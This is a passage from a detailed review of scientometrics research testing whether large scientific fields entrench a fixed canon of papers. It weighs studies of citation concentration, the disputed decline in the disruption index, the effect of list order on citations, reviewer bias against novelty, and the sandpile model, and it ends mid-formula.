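If Evans was right, online searching might explain some of what the 2021 study attributes to field size. It can't explain all of it, because the correlations were already noticeable in the 1970s, before journals went online. Physics Today used the same early correlations to dismiss China's recent growth in research as an explanation. Narrower citation might also be a good thing. The Scholarly Kitchen's *online journal paradox* (2008) suggested that scientific results might be spreading more efficiently than before, with researchers quickly agreeing on what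 matters.

*The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, 2008) used data on 27 million papers to dispute Evans's findings. In medicine, 80 percent of citations within two years went to the most-cited 24 percent of papers published in 1990 and the most-cited 33 percent of those published in 2005. Over the same period, that share of papers rose from 23 to 28 percent in the natural sciences and engineering, and from 19 to 28 percent in the social sciences. The humanities showed no trend.

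These results contradict Evans less than they appear to. He also found that researchers cited more distinct articles every year, but argued that the number would have grown faster without online access. Larivière and colleagues could not test that claim because they had no data on online access. The long decline in concentration that they found was also interrupted in medicine and the natural sciences, where citations became more concentrated from the 1960s until about 1990. Those years make up more than half of the period that Chu and Evans later studied.

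Larivière and colleagues also found a long decline in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, but this is weak evidence that citations spread out because the index falls as the number of papers grows. It is 0.1 if ten papers share citations equally and 0.01 if 100 do. After correcting for growth, Kim and colleagues concluded that citations had neither narrowed, as Evans claimed, nor spread out, as Larivière and colleagues claimed.

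In *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023) show most clearly that the trend in citation concentration depends on how it is measured. They measured the same journals from 1980 to 2020 in four ways. They followed each year's papers forward to see who cited them and looked back from each year's reference lists, each with and without uncited papers. Concentration fell or stayed flat in three of the four. It rose only when they looked back from reference lists and left out uncited papers.

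| Study | Citations counted | Uncited papers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larivière and colleagues | Within two or five years of publication | Included, except in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index | Fell over the century, with a rise from the 1960s to 1990 in two of four fields |
| Kozlowski and colleagues, looking forward | Within two to ten years of publication | Included | Fell by 5 to 8 percent |
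| Kozlowski and colleagues, looking back | From one year's papers to those of recent years | Left out | Rose by 4 to 7 percent |
| Kim and colleagues | Within two years (four and six in checks), corrected for growth | Included | Changed little |
| Chu and Evans | From one year's papers to papers of any age | Apparently left out | Rose with field size |

The fall in uncited papers explains much of the disagreement. Excluding self-citations, 34 percent of papers published in 1980 had no citations after ten years, compared with 11 percent of those published in 2010. A paper that gains its first citation makes the distribution more equal if uncited papers are counted, but more unequal if they are left out, because it then enters at the bottom. The Gini coefficient is very sensitive to uncited papers. *Stakes are higher, risk is lower* (2018) compared journals in three fields and found correlations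 of 0.71 to 0.94 between a journal's coefficient and its percentage of uncited papers.

Kozlowski and colleagues recommend following papers forward and including those without citations, since journals accepted them as part of the scientific record. This is a sensible way to test whether papers of the same age share citations more equally, but a poor way to study a canon, because it excludes most old papers. A 1976 paper could receive more citations than any other in 2005 without affecting the results. New papers could therefore share their citations more equally while the same old papers remained the most cited in the field.

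Even within the forward-looking counts, the trend depends on how many top papers are included. Between 1980 and the end of the series, the top 10 percent of papers' share of two-year citations fell from 50 to 44 percent, but the top 1 percent's share stayed at about 10 percent. Kim and colleagues similarly found that in health research after the mid-2000s, a few of the most-cited papers gained a larger share of citations even as more papers received some citations.

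The result also changes when citations are counted by author instead of by paper. According to Kozlowski and colleagues, Mathias Nielsen and Jens Peter Andersen found in 2021 that the most-cited authors were receiving a growing share of all citations, even after adjusting for more papers and longer reference lists. This can happen without any paper becoming more dominant. If ten papers have ten citations each, an author who worked on six of them has 60 citations and an author who worked on one has ten. Changes in how much people publish, and with how many co-authors, can therefore make citations less equal across authors even as they become more equal across papers.

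### The age of cited papers

If old papers remain the most cited, references should be getting older. Evans, however, found that online access made them younger. The average reference in his data was 5.6 years old, and he estimated that putting another 15 years of issues online would reduce this to less than 4.5. Larivière and colleagues replied that researchers were citing older and older work.

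Pan, Petersen and colleagues (2016), in *The Memory of Science*, examined 837 million references from 1965 to 2012 and found opposite changes that an average would hide. The share of references going to papers less than about six years old fell, as did the share going to very old papers (those over about 50 years old in the natural sciences), while the share going to papers between these ages grew by about a quarter. A study by He and colleagues found that the oldest reference in a typical paper was getting older, while the share of one-year-old references was falling in papers that became well cited. The change is largest among the most-cited papers. Houssard and colleagues found that the average age of the papers that together receive 80 percent of a discipline's citations had risen by almost five years.

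This fits the idea of an ageing canon, but references also depend on what is available to cite. During the two world wars, scientists published fewer papers, and Larivière and colleagues report that the cited literature became older. A field that grows at a steady rate always has the same mix of old and new papers, and the mix ages only when growth slows. Some ageing could therefore come from slower growth, the opposite of the cause proposed in the 2021 hypothesis. Older papers have also become easier to find, and a study by He and colleagues suggests that online databases helped researchers who wrote well-cited papers cite older work after 2000.

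A simulation by Pan and colleagues shows why the age of cited papers is poor evidence of how concentrated citations are. The simulated authors found some papers directly and others through the reference lists of papers they had already found. When the share found through reference lists rose from 20 to 40 percent, references shifted towards middle-aged papers and citations became more unequal. When reference lists lengthened faster, references shifted in the same direction, but citations became more equal.

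### A fixed canon and the pace of discovery

Some papers, such as Bradford's on a protein method in molecular biology, stay at the top because they are still useful. Physics Today points to an even more famous protein method, from a 1951 paper by Oliver Lowry and colleagues that topped a 2014 list of the 100 most-cited papers in science. As more laboratories open, more need to measure protein, and they have little reason to change a method that works. The top of the ranking can therefore stay the same even if researchers have no trouble noticing new ideas.

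Physics Today rejects methods papers as a general explanation, at least for physics. The most-cited papers in the journal *Applied Physics Letters* are not about methods, and one of them helped Shuji Nakamura win a Nobel prize for the blue LED. A direct test would be to remove methods papers from each subject and measure turnover among the most-cited papers that remain.

The content of papers can change even when the most-cited paper does not. *The continuing evolution of publishing in the biological sciences* tracked words in abstracts and found that mentions of chromatography declined, while mentions of spectrometry and terms for quantitative and interdisciplinary work rose. The vocabulary of consecutive years also became more alike, by about 0.2 percent a year, which could mean that biology was changing more slowly. But if the number of abstracts grew, chance could again explain the trend,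 because word frequencies vary less at random in a larger sample.

Chu and Evans turn to economics for evidence of slower progress that doesn't depend on citations. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists compared rates of improvement with the number of researchers needed to achieve them. Their best-known example is the computer chip, whose density had doubled about every two years for decades. They estimated that each doubling now took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

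Progress per researcher fell, but chips kept improving at roughly the same percentage rate. The estimate of that fall also depends on treating every doubling as the same amount of progress. If progress is measured by the number of transistors added, each later researcher achieved far more, because going from one billion transistors to two billion adds a million times as many as going from one thousand to two thousand.

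The cause of the decline is also disputed. Economist Writing Every Day's *Boutique Science* describes a debate between people who think the easy discoveries came first and people who blame the bureaucracy of modern research, and adds the 2021 study's explanation as a third. Any of the three could account for the decline, because the number of researchers grew during the same period that easy problems ran out and bureaucracy increased. Separating them would require comparing fields that grew at different rates over the same years and checking whether progress per researcher fell most where the canon had become most fixed.

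## The dispute over whether papers have become less disruptive

The fifth and sixth of Chu and Evans's six predictions depend on the disruption index, D. They predicted that disruptive papers (D above zero) and highly disruptive papers (D above 0.0256) would each make up a smaller proportion of papers in large fields, and found that both proportions were much lower there. Since 2023, researchers have argued about whether falling scores reflect a change in science or a fault in the index or the data. They argue mostly about change over time, but the same questions arise for field size, because most fields grew over the same decades.

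The argument began with *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), in which Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk calculated D for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They counted citations from the five years after publication and found that average scores had fallen since the middle of the twentieth century. An early draft, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), puts the steepest falls before 1970 for papers and before 1990 for patents. The findings came up in Congressional hearings and in speeches by White House officials, according to The Economist.

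Park, Leahey and Funk found that the number of highly disruptive papers had stayed about the same while the literature grew. If 1,000 such papers appeared every year while the literature grew from 100,000 papers a year to a million, their share would fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Chu and Evans's sixth prediction would then be correct, even though scientists would be overturning old work as often as before.

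### How growth lowers high scores

The table shows how growth can affect a hypothetical paper's score. The score is (i − j) / (i + j + k), where i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but not its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only the references.

| | i | j | k | D | Above 0? | Above 0.0256? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 10 | 70 | 0.10 | Yes | Yes |
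| References become famous | 20 | 10 | 970 | 0.01 | Yes | No |
| All counts grow tenfold | 200 | 100 | 700 | 0.10 | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, 900 more papers cite only the references, and D falls from 0.10 to 0.01. The paper still counts as disruptive in the test of the fifth prediction, but it is no longer in the top 5 percent in Chu and Evans's data. It would leave the top 5 percent once k reached 361.

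*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) attributes the long decline in D to growth in the number of citations. It rewrites the index as (i − j)/(i + j) divided by 1 + k/(i + j). The first part always lies between −1 and 1, while the second has no upper limit, so D moves towards zero as k grows relative to i + j. The total number of citations in the Web of Science has grown by about 5 percent a year, doubling every 13.6 years. Growth in the number of papers accounts for roughly two-thirds of that rate, and longer reference lists account for the rest. The average article in *Nature* had seven references in 1970 and 51 in 2020.

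They reason that growth in the number of papers would not by itself lower D, because k and i + j would grow together, as in the third row of the table. Longer reference lists would lower D, because they give later authors more opportunities to cite a paper's references without citing the paper. The same team tested this in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) by simulating literatures in which the number of papers grew by 3.3 percent a year. The distribution of D stayed stable when every new paper cited 25 earlier ones, but D moved towards zero when reference lists lengthened.

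This is awkward for Chu and Evans, whose hypothesis is about the number of papers. But when a paper cites famous work, k can grow faster than i + j. Suppose a field becomes ten times larger and a famous paper keeps its share of citations, so it receives ten times as many. An average new paper still receives about as many as before, because ten times as many new papers share the larger total. For a new paper that cites the famous one, k therefore grows and i + j does not, as in the second row. High scores would become rarer in large fields even if the famous papers' share of citations did not rise, and rarer still if it did. Chu and Evans's first prediction is that this share rises, so their sixth prediction is partly a consequence of the first and gives it little independent support.

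Park, Leahey and Funk had anticipated the problem of citation inflation. In one of their checks, they subtracted a paper's number of references from k. Petersen and colleagues reply that this barely changes D when k is large. If the paper in the second row had 30 references, subtracting them would raise D only from 0.0100 to 0.0103.

Petersen and colleagues also tested their claim that longer reference lists lower D with something close to an experiment. From 2011 to 2015, the journal *PNAS* published some articles at the usual length and others online in a longer format called PNAS Plus. The two kinds were otherwise very similar, and comparing them supported the claim. However, authors who chose the longer format may have had more earlier work to discuss.

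When Petersen and colleagues adjusted for reference lists and other features of 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, they found that D had risen slightly after 2005. The total change over the two decades was only 0.00045. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), written by the team behind the 2023 study and two colleagues, replies that this period comes after the steepest decline. It adds that excluding papers with fewer than ten references or more than 1,000 citations may have removed disruptive work. These are fair objections to the slight rise, but they don't answer the point about k, which applies to any period.

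Averages of D also give every paper equal weight, however often it is cited. *Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?* (2023) points out that a paper with two citations and a score of −1 cancels out one with 1,000 citations and a score of 1. Petersen and colleagues report that a version of the index weighted to allow for growth rose from the early 1990s to 2013.

### How longer reference lists can change the sign

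Counting papers with D above zero avoids the problem with k. In a 2024 preprint of their article on citation inflation, Petersen and colleagues accept that inflation may seem to affect the sign of D less, but argue that the sign is still unreliable because it depends on complete records and on citing habits, such as how often authors cite themselves.

Longer reference lists can also turn a positive score negative. Suppose 30 later papers cite a paper, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of also citing any given one of its references. If the paper has nine references, which Petersen and colleagues give as the average for the 1960s, each later paper has a 63 percent chance (0.95⁹) of citing none of them. About 19 of the 30 will cite the paper without any of its references and 11 will cite it with at least one, so D is positive. If the paper has 23 references, the average for the 2000s, and the chance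 of citing each one is still 1 in 20, the chance of citing none falls to 31 percent. About nine will then cite the paper without any of its references and 21 will cite it with at least one, so D is negative.

Real papers follow a similar pattern. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, examined 47 million papers with at least five references. The average D was positive for papers with fewer than about 11 references and negative for those with more. It fell steeply up to about 30 references and then levelled off near zero. This complicates the usual comparison between Watson and Crick's high-scoring paper on DNA and the low-scoring Human Genome Project paper. Petersen and colleagues note that the DNA paper has six references and the Human Genome Project paper has 452.

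Huang and Xie then randomly shuffled the citations, keeping the number that each paper made and received nearly the same. D still fell as reference lists grew longer, by about 85 percent as much as in the real data, so most of the fall can occur without any difference in how disruptive the papers are. But the average no longer became negative, because shuffling leaves almost no later papers that cite both a paper and its references, so j is close to zero. The change of sign in the real data therefore depends on which papers authors choose to cite together.

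Whether that makes the change of sign an error depends on why reference lists have grown. If authors now add references out of habit or to satisfy reviewers, a negative score is weak evidence about their work. If papers now draw on more earlier research, they are in some sense less of a break with the past, and a lower score is appropriate. Both are probably happening, and reference counts alone can't separate them.

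### Papers recorded without references

Another criticism concerns papers for which a database lists no references. With no references for later papers to cite, j and k are both zero, so D equals i/i, the maximum score of 1, as soon as one later paper cites the focal paper. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers with a score of 1 in the Web of Science data that Park, Leahey and Funk had used. A fault in the plotting software had left these papers out of the 2023 study's charts of score distributions, but the study's averages included them.

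They make up only 4.3 percent of the 22.5 million papers, but because each scores 1, they add 0.043 to the average. Park, Leahey and Funk have since given the average as 0.040. If the two figures cover the same papers, the other papers must average slightly below zero. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

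Holst and colleagues next looked at where such scores come from. In an open database called SciSciNet, 97 percent of papers scoring 1 had no recorded references, and such papers had become less common over time. When the researchers looked up 100 of these papers, 93 did have references in the original document. They concluded that the 2023 study had mainly measured the improvement of databases.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, blame SciSciNet, where the share of papers without references is about three times that in the Web of Science. They matched most of the papers in Holst and colleagues' sample to a more detailed database and found that 20 percent were not research. The sample included millions of editorials, letters and obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 children's books by Dr. Seuss. They also found that the Web of Science contained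 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had looked up. It had references for 45 of those, and the 2023 study had excluded the other three.

This greatly weakens the 93 percent figure as evidence about the Web of Science. But it doesn't explain why removing papers that score 1 flattened the decline in the Web of Science data too. Park and colleagues defend keeping papers without references because some of them, such as Dennis Gabor's 1948 paper on holography, opened new areas of research. But a paper without references has none to displace, so Gabor's would score 1 even if it had opened no new area of research, provided that at least one later paper cited it.

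Park and colleagues also used their critics' regression, which adjusts for papers without references. In the Web of Science, the predicted score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. That is nearly as large as the gap between the average paper (0.040) and the average Nobel-winning paper (0.131). The size of the fall is a stronger argument than its statistical significance, which they stress, because with 22 million papers even a trivial fall could be significant.

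A fall of 0.082 is hard to reconcile with the nearly flat line that Holst and colleagues obtained. The difference could come from the regression's other adjustments, or from papers that have references and still score 1, which Holst and colleagues removed in their simpler test. The two teams also disagree about the data. Holst told The Economist that his team had reconstructed the 2023 study's use of the Web of Science, but Funk said they had done so improperly. Outsiders can't easily check, because the database is not open and its licence prevented Park, Leahey and Funk from publishing the records for individual papers.

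Their other main result uses SciSciNet, excluding papers with no references. Between 1945 and 2010, the average paper's D fell by 15.5 percentile points, compared with a shift of 13.2 points towards citing older work. But percentiles can make a small change look large, because most scores are close to zero and a tiny change in D can move a paper past millions of others. Petersen and colleagues had made the same criticism of earlier research on D.

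Both sides also compared real citations with randomly shuffled ones. Holst and colleagues found that D fell just as much after shuffling, and took this as proof that the decline was artificial. Park and colleagues answer that shuffling leaves k almost unchanged, so any effect of k on the average will appear in both versions. When they left k out of the formula, D fell in the real data and stayed flat in the shuffled data. The shuffled data are a weak comparison, because shuffling leaves almost no papers that cite both a paper and its references, which keeps the score close to its maximum of 1. The fall in the real data is more useful, because k can't have caused it. It means that later authors have become more likely to cite a paper together with its references.

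*Nature* published the criticism and a reply by Park, Leahey and Funk on 12 August 2026. By then Holst and colleagues had softened their title, claiming only that faulty data "can partially drive" the decline. But VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, quotes his supervisor, Vincent Ginis, as saying that almost all of the decline disappears once the data are corrected. Ginis adds that this does not show that science is becoming more disruptive. In the statement by INSEAD, Park's business school, Funk says the remaining question is why disruptiveness is declining, which assumes that the disputed decline is real.

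### The 105 studies

Funk's confidence is based partly on an inventory by Wu and colleagues, whose team includes the 2023 study's three authors. They collected 1,587 works that cite one of four well-known papers on disruption, added others by hand, and kept the 105 studies with evidence about change over time. The large majority report a decline. Many of the studies focus on another topic, such as team size, and mention the trend only in passing, so their authors had less reason to look for a particular result.

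A study of 41 million papers from the open database OpenAlex bears directly on the fifth prediction. It found that the share of papers with D above zero fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to less than 20 percent in 2020. Chu and Evans found a similar contrast between fields publishing 1,000 papers a year, where the share was 49 percent, and fields publishing 100,000, where it was 13 percent. The OpenAlex study also found that the absolute number of highly disruptive papers stayed stable, as Park, Leahey and Funk had reported.

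The 105 studies are not independent, because most use some version of the same index and many use the same data. Wu and colleagues list 20 studies that use Microsoft Academic Graph and seven that use SciSciNet, which derives from it. If SciSciNet is as unreliable as Park and colleagues say, some of the studies that support their findings have the same problem, unless those studies removed the faulty records. Repeating a measurement in several databases also doesn't correct for longer reference lists, because the lists have grown in all of them.

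Wu and colleagues answer that researchers have found declines without using citations, including in studies of car models, mobile phones, Japanese woodblock prints and recordings of Brazilian forró music. These things have no reference lists, so longer lists can't explain the declines, but studying them can't show whether scientific papers have become less disruptive. The inventory has some text-based evidence about papers, including a study of 1.09 million social science papers, but most of its evidence that doesn't rely on citations concerns companies, products, patents and art.

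The inventory also lists exceptions, such as rising disruption in fetal surgery and in AI research after 2014. Wu and colleagues argue that a purely mechanical error would not produce such organised differences between fields. This is a good argument against an error that affects every field equally. But reference list length and record quality vary between fields, so errors arising from them would vary too.

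### What the index picks out

Even a perfectly measured D might not identify the papers that change a field. Larrègue and Gingras make this point by re-examining a 2026 article in *Science* that used D to argue that older scientists disrupt less. In its data, Iraq (57.5 percent) and Nigeria (56 percent) have the highest shares of papers with D above zero, compared with 34.3 percent for India and 26.9 percent for China. They suggest that scientists in small or poorly funded research systems may cite differently, for example by replacing internationally known references with local ones. They also note that a paper with only three citing papers can have a positive score, if two of them cite none of its references and the third cites one.

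Since these percentages use only the sign of D, they cast doubt on the safer of Chu and Evans's two tests. The ten countries with the highest shares average about 1,800 publications, and the ten with the lowest average about 27,000. Chu and Evans found a similar pattern across fields, but reading overload in a field can't explain why papers from a small country score higher, because a country's scientists contribute to many international fields. Something else must cause the differences between countries, and it could also affect comparisons between fields.

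Missing references may explain part of the 49 percent of papers with positive scores in small fields. If a database omits some of a paper's references, later papers that cite both the paper and those references will seem to cite the paper alone, which moves them from j to i and raises D. Park and colleagues warn that records are especially poor in the humanities, where authors often put references in footnotes, and they left the humanities out of their study for that reason. Some of the smallest subjects in the 2021 study are in the humanities.

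Citing a paper without its references can also mean something other than disruption. A biologist who uses Bradford's protein method may cite it without citing the chemistry it built on. This adds to i, although the biologist only needed to measure some protein. In *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, Fang and Evans (2025) try to separate such uses by looking at what else the citing paper cites. They call a citation foundational if the citing paper also cites more of the later papers that cite the work than of the work's own references, extensional if it cites more of the references, and generalising if it cites neither. The biologist's citation would be generalising, as are 74 percent of the citations that count as disruptive under D.

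The table gives the average share of a paper's citations in each group. Fang and Evans included only papers with at least five citations in their first five years.

| Share of citations (%) | 1950 | 1990 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational | 5.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extensional | 53.6 | 76.2 | 59.6 |
| Generalising | 40.5 | 21.4 | 38.2 |

James Evans, who co-wrote the 2021 study, now says that much of the apparent decline in novelty is a shift in where innovation happens. He and Fang say scientists increasingly produce tools, data, software and reviews that people in other fields can use, and less often start new lines of research within a field. They say scientists have redirected their creative effort, and they deny that creativity has declined. Wu and colleagues nevertheless count an earlier version of Evans and Fang's study as evidence of decline, because foundational citations became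 less common.

This account is compatible with the 2021 hypothesis, which concerns progress within fields. But most of the fall in foundational citations happened before 1990, and their share has barely changed since, although the literature has kept growing. This only weakly supports field size as the cause, even allowing for how little room a share of 2.5 percent has to fall. The recovery after 1990 is also uncertain, because the low point for generalising citations moved to about 2010 when Fang and Evans included papers with no recorded references. A rise in generalising citations should also raise D, but the OpenAlex study in the inventory found that the share of positive scores kept falling until 2020. The two studies may disagree because they select papers differently.

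Research on team size gives the clearest sign that longer reference lists can reverse a conclusion. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans reported in 2019 that small teams produce more disruptive papers than large ones. Huang and Xie reproduced that pattern, but found that large teams' papers also have longer reference lists. They randomly deleted references from those papers until teams of every size had similar numbers, then recalculated D and found that it rose with team size. They don't treat this as proof that adding people causes disruption, because deleting references also changes which earlier works count as a paper's predecessors.

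Huang and Xie propose comparing a paper with one reference at a time and averaging the results. They tested this version and D by measuring how often a paper from a list of recognised breakthroughs scored higher than an ordinary one. A useless measure would rank the breakthrough higher half the time. D did so 73 percent of the time for Nobel-winning papers, but only 40 percent for milestones in the *Physical Review* journals and 26 percent for *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year. The new version did so 94 to 98 percent of the time on all six lists they tried.

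The new version's success at identifying prize-winning papers may be partly due to how often those papers are cited. A paper with 1,000 citations will usually have many more than any of the papers it cites, which raises its score, and prize-winning papers are often heavily cited. Huang and Xie checked that the number of references alone could not identify the winners, but the number of citations is a more obvious alternative explanation. Their criticism of the original index doesn't depend on whether the new one is better.

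### Comparing fields within physics

Most of this research compares years, teams or countries. Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Disruptive papers in science are losing impact*, directly compared fields of different sizes. They used 482,566 papers from American Physical Society journals, where authors choose standard codes to describe their topics. They treated each code as a field and the number of papers with that code as its size. Because the papers all come from one discipline and one publisher, citing habits and the quality of records should vary less between these fields than between, say, oncology and history.

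In larger fields of physics, the more disruptive half of papers received fewer citations than average in their first five years. The correlation between citations and D was also lower in larger fields, and the most-cited 1 percent of papers generally had a larger share of citations. Physics papers with D above zero similarly went from receiving more citations than average before 1960 to receiving fewer after 2000.

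This finding supports the idea behind the 2021 hypothesis, that people in large fields overlook unusual work. It is weaker evidence for the two predictions about disruption, because it concerns how many citations disruptive papers receive, not how common they are. Zeng and colleagues also measured a field's size by the total number of papers with its code, which doesn't distinguish a field that grew quickly from one that has existed longer. They matched papers by number of references when they studied change over time, but report no such matching when comparing fields.

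Among physics papers with similar numbers of references, D fell over time for the most-cited papers and rose slightly for the least-cited. Longer reference lists therefore can't explain the whole decline in physics, at least for the most-cited papers. Zeng and colleagues also found that, over the decades, papers that cite older or less popular work, or unusual combinations of work, have received relatively fewer citations. This result doesn't use D, and longer reference lists can't explain it either.

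Of the two predictions, the fifth holds, but only as a description of how people cite. Later authors less often cite a new paper without also citing its references, both in large fields and in recent decades. The sign of D can show this even when k is very large, and researchers have found the change over time in more than one database. It is much less certain that field size is the cause, or that the change means fewer new ideas. Chu and Evans did not separate size from time in this part of their study, and longer reference lists and missing records could both have contributed to the difference they found. A fair test would compare papers from the same year, with complete records and equal numbers of references, in fields of different sizes.

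The sixth prediction may also be correct, but the 2021 figures can't establish it, because high values of k could make high scores rarer in large fields even if later authors treated new papers the same way.

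## Tests of the mechanism: reading order and simulated literatures

Chu and Evans proposed two causes for a fixed canon, overload and crowding, and both can be studied without using the citation patterns of whole fields. On overload, other researchers have studied how people read and review when there is too much to read. The evidence on crowding comes almost entirely from simulations.

### The order of papers in a weekly email

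If readers are short of time, things unrelated to a paper's merit should affect whether they read it. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that circulates economics papers before journals publish them, unintentionally created a test. Every Monday it emails a list of the week's new papers, about 20 on average, to more than 23,000 subscribers. Until September 2015 it listed them in the order staff finished processing them. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) compared the views and downloads (about 2,100 papers) and citations (about 2,000 papers) of papers from the same email.

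The first paper on the list got 33 percent more views, 29 percent more downloads and 27 percent more citations than the others. The citation figure is the least certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 52 percent. The order was not strictly random, because papers delayed in processing tended to come earlier. Feenberg and colleagues adjusted for delays and for the day of submission, and found that papers by highly cited authors were no more likely than others to be listed first.

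The last paper on the list also got extra views and downloads. This looks more like skimming than reading down the list until tired, because readers who tired would neglect the last paper. Subscribers with university addresses favoured the first paper almost as much as everyone else did.

The table gives the advantage of first place in different weeks, after allowing for a steady change in attention down the list.

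| Advantage of first place (%) | Views | Downloads | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weeks | 34 | 31 | 30 |
| More than 20 papers | 39 | 36 | 40 |
| 20 papers or fewer | 30 | 34 | 25 |
| July and August | 25 | 12 | 22 |
| Rest of the year | 37 | 38 | 29 |

The comparison of long and short lists is the most relevant to field size. Being listed first helped more on long lists, as one would expect if overload matters, and less in summer, when academics may be less busy. But all of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

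This is good evidence that, when attention is limited, the arbitrary order in which papers are listed can affect their citations, but it doesn't show that readers favor famous papers. Every paper in the email was new, and a different one came first each week, so readers' preference for the first paper helped some new papers by chance and did not protect old ones. The only hint about fame from Feenberg and colleagues is that the second paper got far fewer downloads than usual when the first had a highly cited author, but that comparison rests on five weeks.

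### Reviewers and unfamiliar work

Overload is also supposed to make reviewers turn down unfamiliar work, but studies of whether reviewers penalise novelty disagree.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned proposals to evaluators, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Random assignment kept evaluators from choosing what they judged, but the novel proposals could still have been weaker.

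Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, called a published paper novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with an Impact Factor (the average number of recent citations per article) 18 percent lower than comparable papers did. Moderately novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited only when Wang and colleagues counted citations over at least nine years. Novel papers got more citations than other papers did from outside their own field, but not from within it. Chu and Evans would expect this if a field's own canon holds new work back.

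The largest study of journal decisions suggests the opposite. For *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues obtained review files for two biology journals, *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 47 physics journals. They scored every pair of journals in a manuscript's reference list by how often other papers cite the two together, compared with chance. They measured a manuscript's novelty by its most unusual pairs and its conventionality by its typical pair, so a manuscript could score highly on both.

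Journals accepted 32 percent of the manuscripts. They accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional. Outside reviewers showed little preference either way. Editors favoured novelty both when choosing which manuscripts to send for review and when making the final decision. Among manuscripts that reviewers liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 points more often, and 18 points more often at *Cell*.

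Teplitskiy and colleagues explain the difference from grant competitions with a model by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom. An idea can change people's minds only if they doubted it beforehand. Unlike someone submitting a finished paper, a grant applicant has no results to overcome that doubt, so even unbiased evaluators will give a surprising proposal a lower score. This accounts well for the low scores that Boudreau and colleagues found, but not for the lower Impact Factors that Wang and colleagues found, which concern finished papers. Wang and colleagues measured first-ever combinations, which are more extreme than the unusual combinations that Teplitskiy and colleagues measured. Wang and colleagues also couldn't see rejections, and some researchers may have sent novel papers to modest journals without trying others first.

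The 49-journal study could score a rejected manuscript only if another journal later published it, so about half of the manuscripts that *Cell* rejected are missing. If the most unusual papers were also the most likely to go unpublished after a rejection, the study would understate the risk of writing a novel paper.

Its results still fit part of the 2021 argument. The premium for conventionality was more than three times the premium for novelty, so the safest manuscript had a few unusual references among many ordinary ones, as we would expect if authors needed famous papers as badges. However, the study measured which journals authors cited together, not whether the cited papers were famous. *Cell* was an exception, as its editors were less likely to send highly conventional manuscripts out for review. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that it may be one of the few journals with enough time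 and expertise to judge complex new ideas. If so, overload could be a problem at the others, but the study did not measure workload.

Two studies suggest what reviewers respond to. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, studied 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications* together with their reviews. Highly innovative papers got more favourable reviews when they used more promotional language. This may be a sign that reviewers are short of time, since reviewers with plenty of time should need less prompting to notice that a paper is new, but the sample included only papers that had passed review. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) reports that reviewers gave higher ratings for empirical novelty to papers with a larger share of references from the previous two years, and lower ratings to papers with more references over five years old. Ratings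 for technical novelty hardly depended on the age of the references. These results are some evidence against the idea that authors must cite an established canon to get past reviewers, unless the famous papers are themselves recent.

The overload argument claims that reviewers resist novelty and that a flood of papers makes them resist it more. These studies provide evidence only on the first claim. None of them compares reviewers in large fields with reviewers in small ones, or the same reviewers when they are busy and when they are not.

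### Sandpiles and the drip rate

Crowding is harder to observe, because it concerns ideas that never spread. Chu and Evans based their argument for it on a sandpile model that the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced in 1987. In this model, grains land one at a time on a grid of squares. When a square holds four grains it topples, sending one grain to each of its four neighbours, which may make them topple too. An avalanche is all the toppling that follows from one grain. Grains leave the pile only by falling off the edge.

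With a slow drip, the next grain lands only after all toppling has stopped. The pile fills until many squares are one grain short of toppling. After that, a new grain may do nothing, disturb a few squares or set off an avalanche across the whole pile.

Physicists explain this by treating an avalanche as a branching process, which works like a family tree. Let m be the average number of topplings that each toppling directly causes. *Self-organization without conservation* (2009) explains that if m is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last on average, and avalanches stop after a typical number of generations. If m is above 1, they can continue indefinitely. A slowly fed pile settles where m is 1. When m is lower, few grains reach the edge, so the pile fills up and m rises. When m is higher, large avalanches carry sand off the edge and m falls.

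At the boundary, avalanches can be any size, and no size is typical. In the simplest version, the number of avalanches of size n is proportional to n^(−3/2), according to *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), so an avalanche 100 times as large is 1,000 times as rare.

A faster drip changes this. Johan Chu had worked on the mathematics earlier, in the physics department of the California Institute of Technology. Adami and Chu, in *Critical and Near-Critical Branching Processes*, give the formula

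m = 1 / (1 + r)

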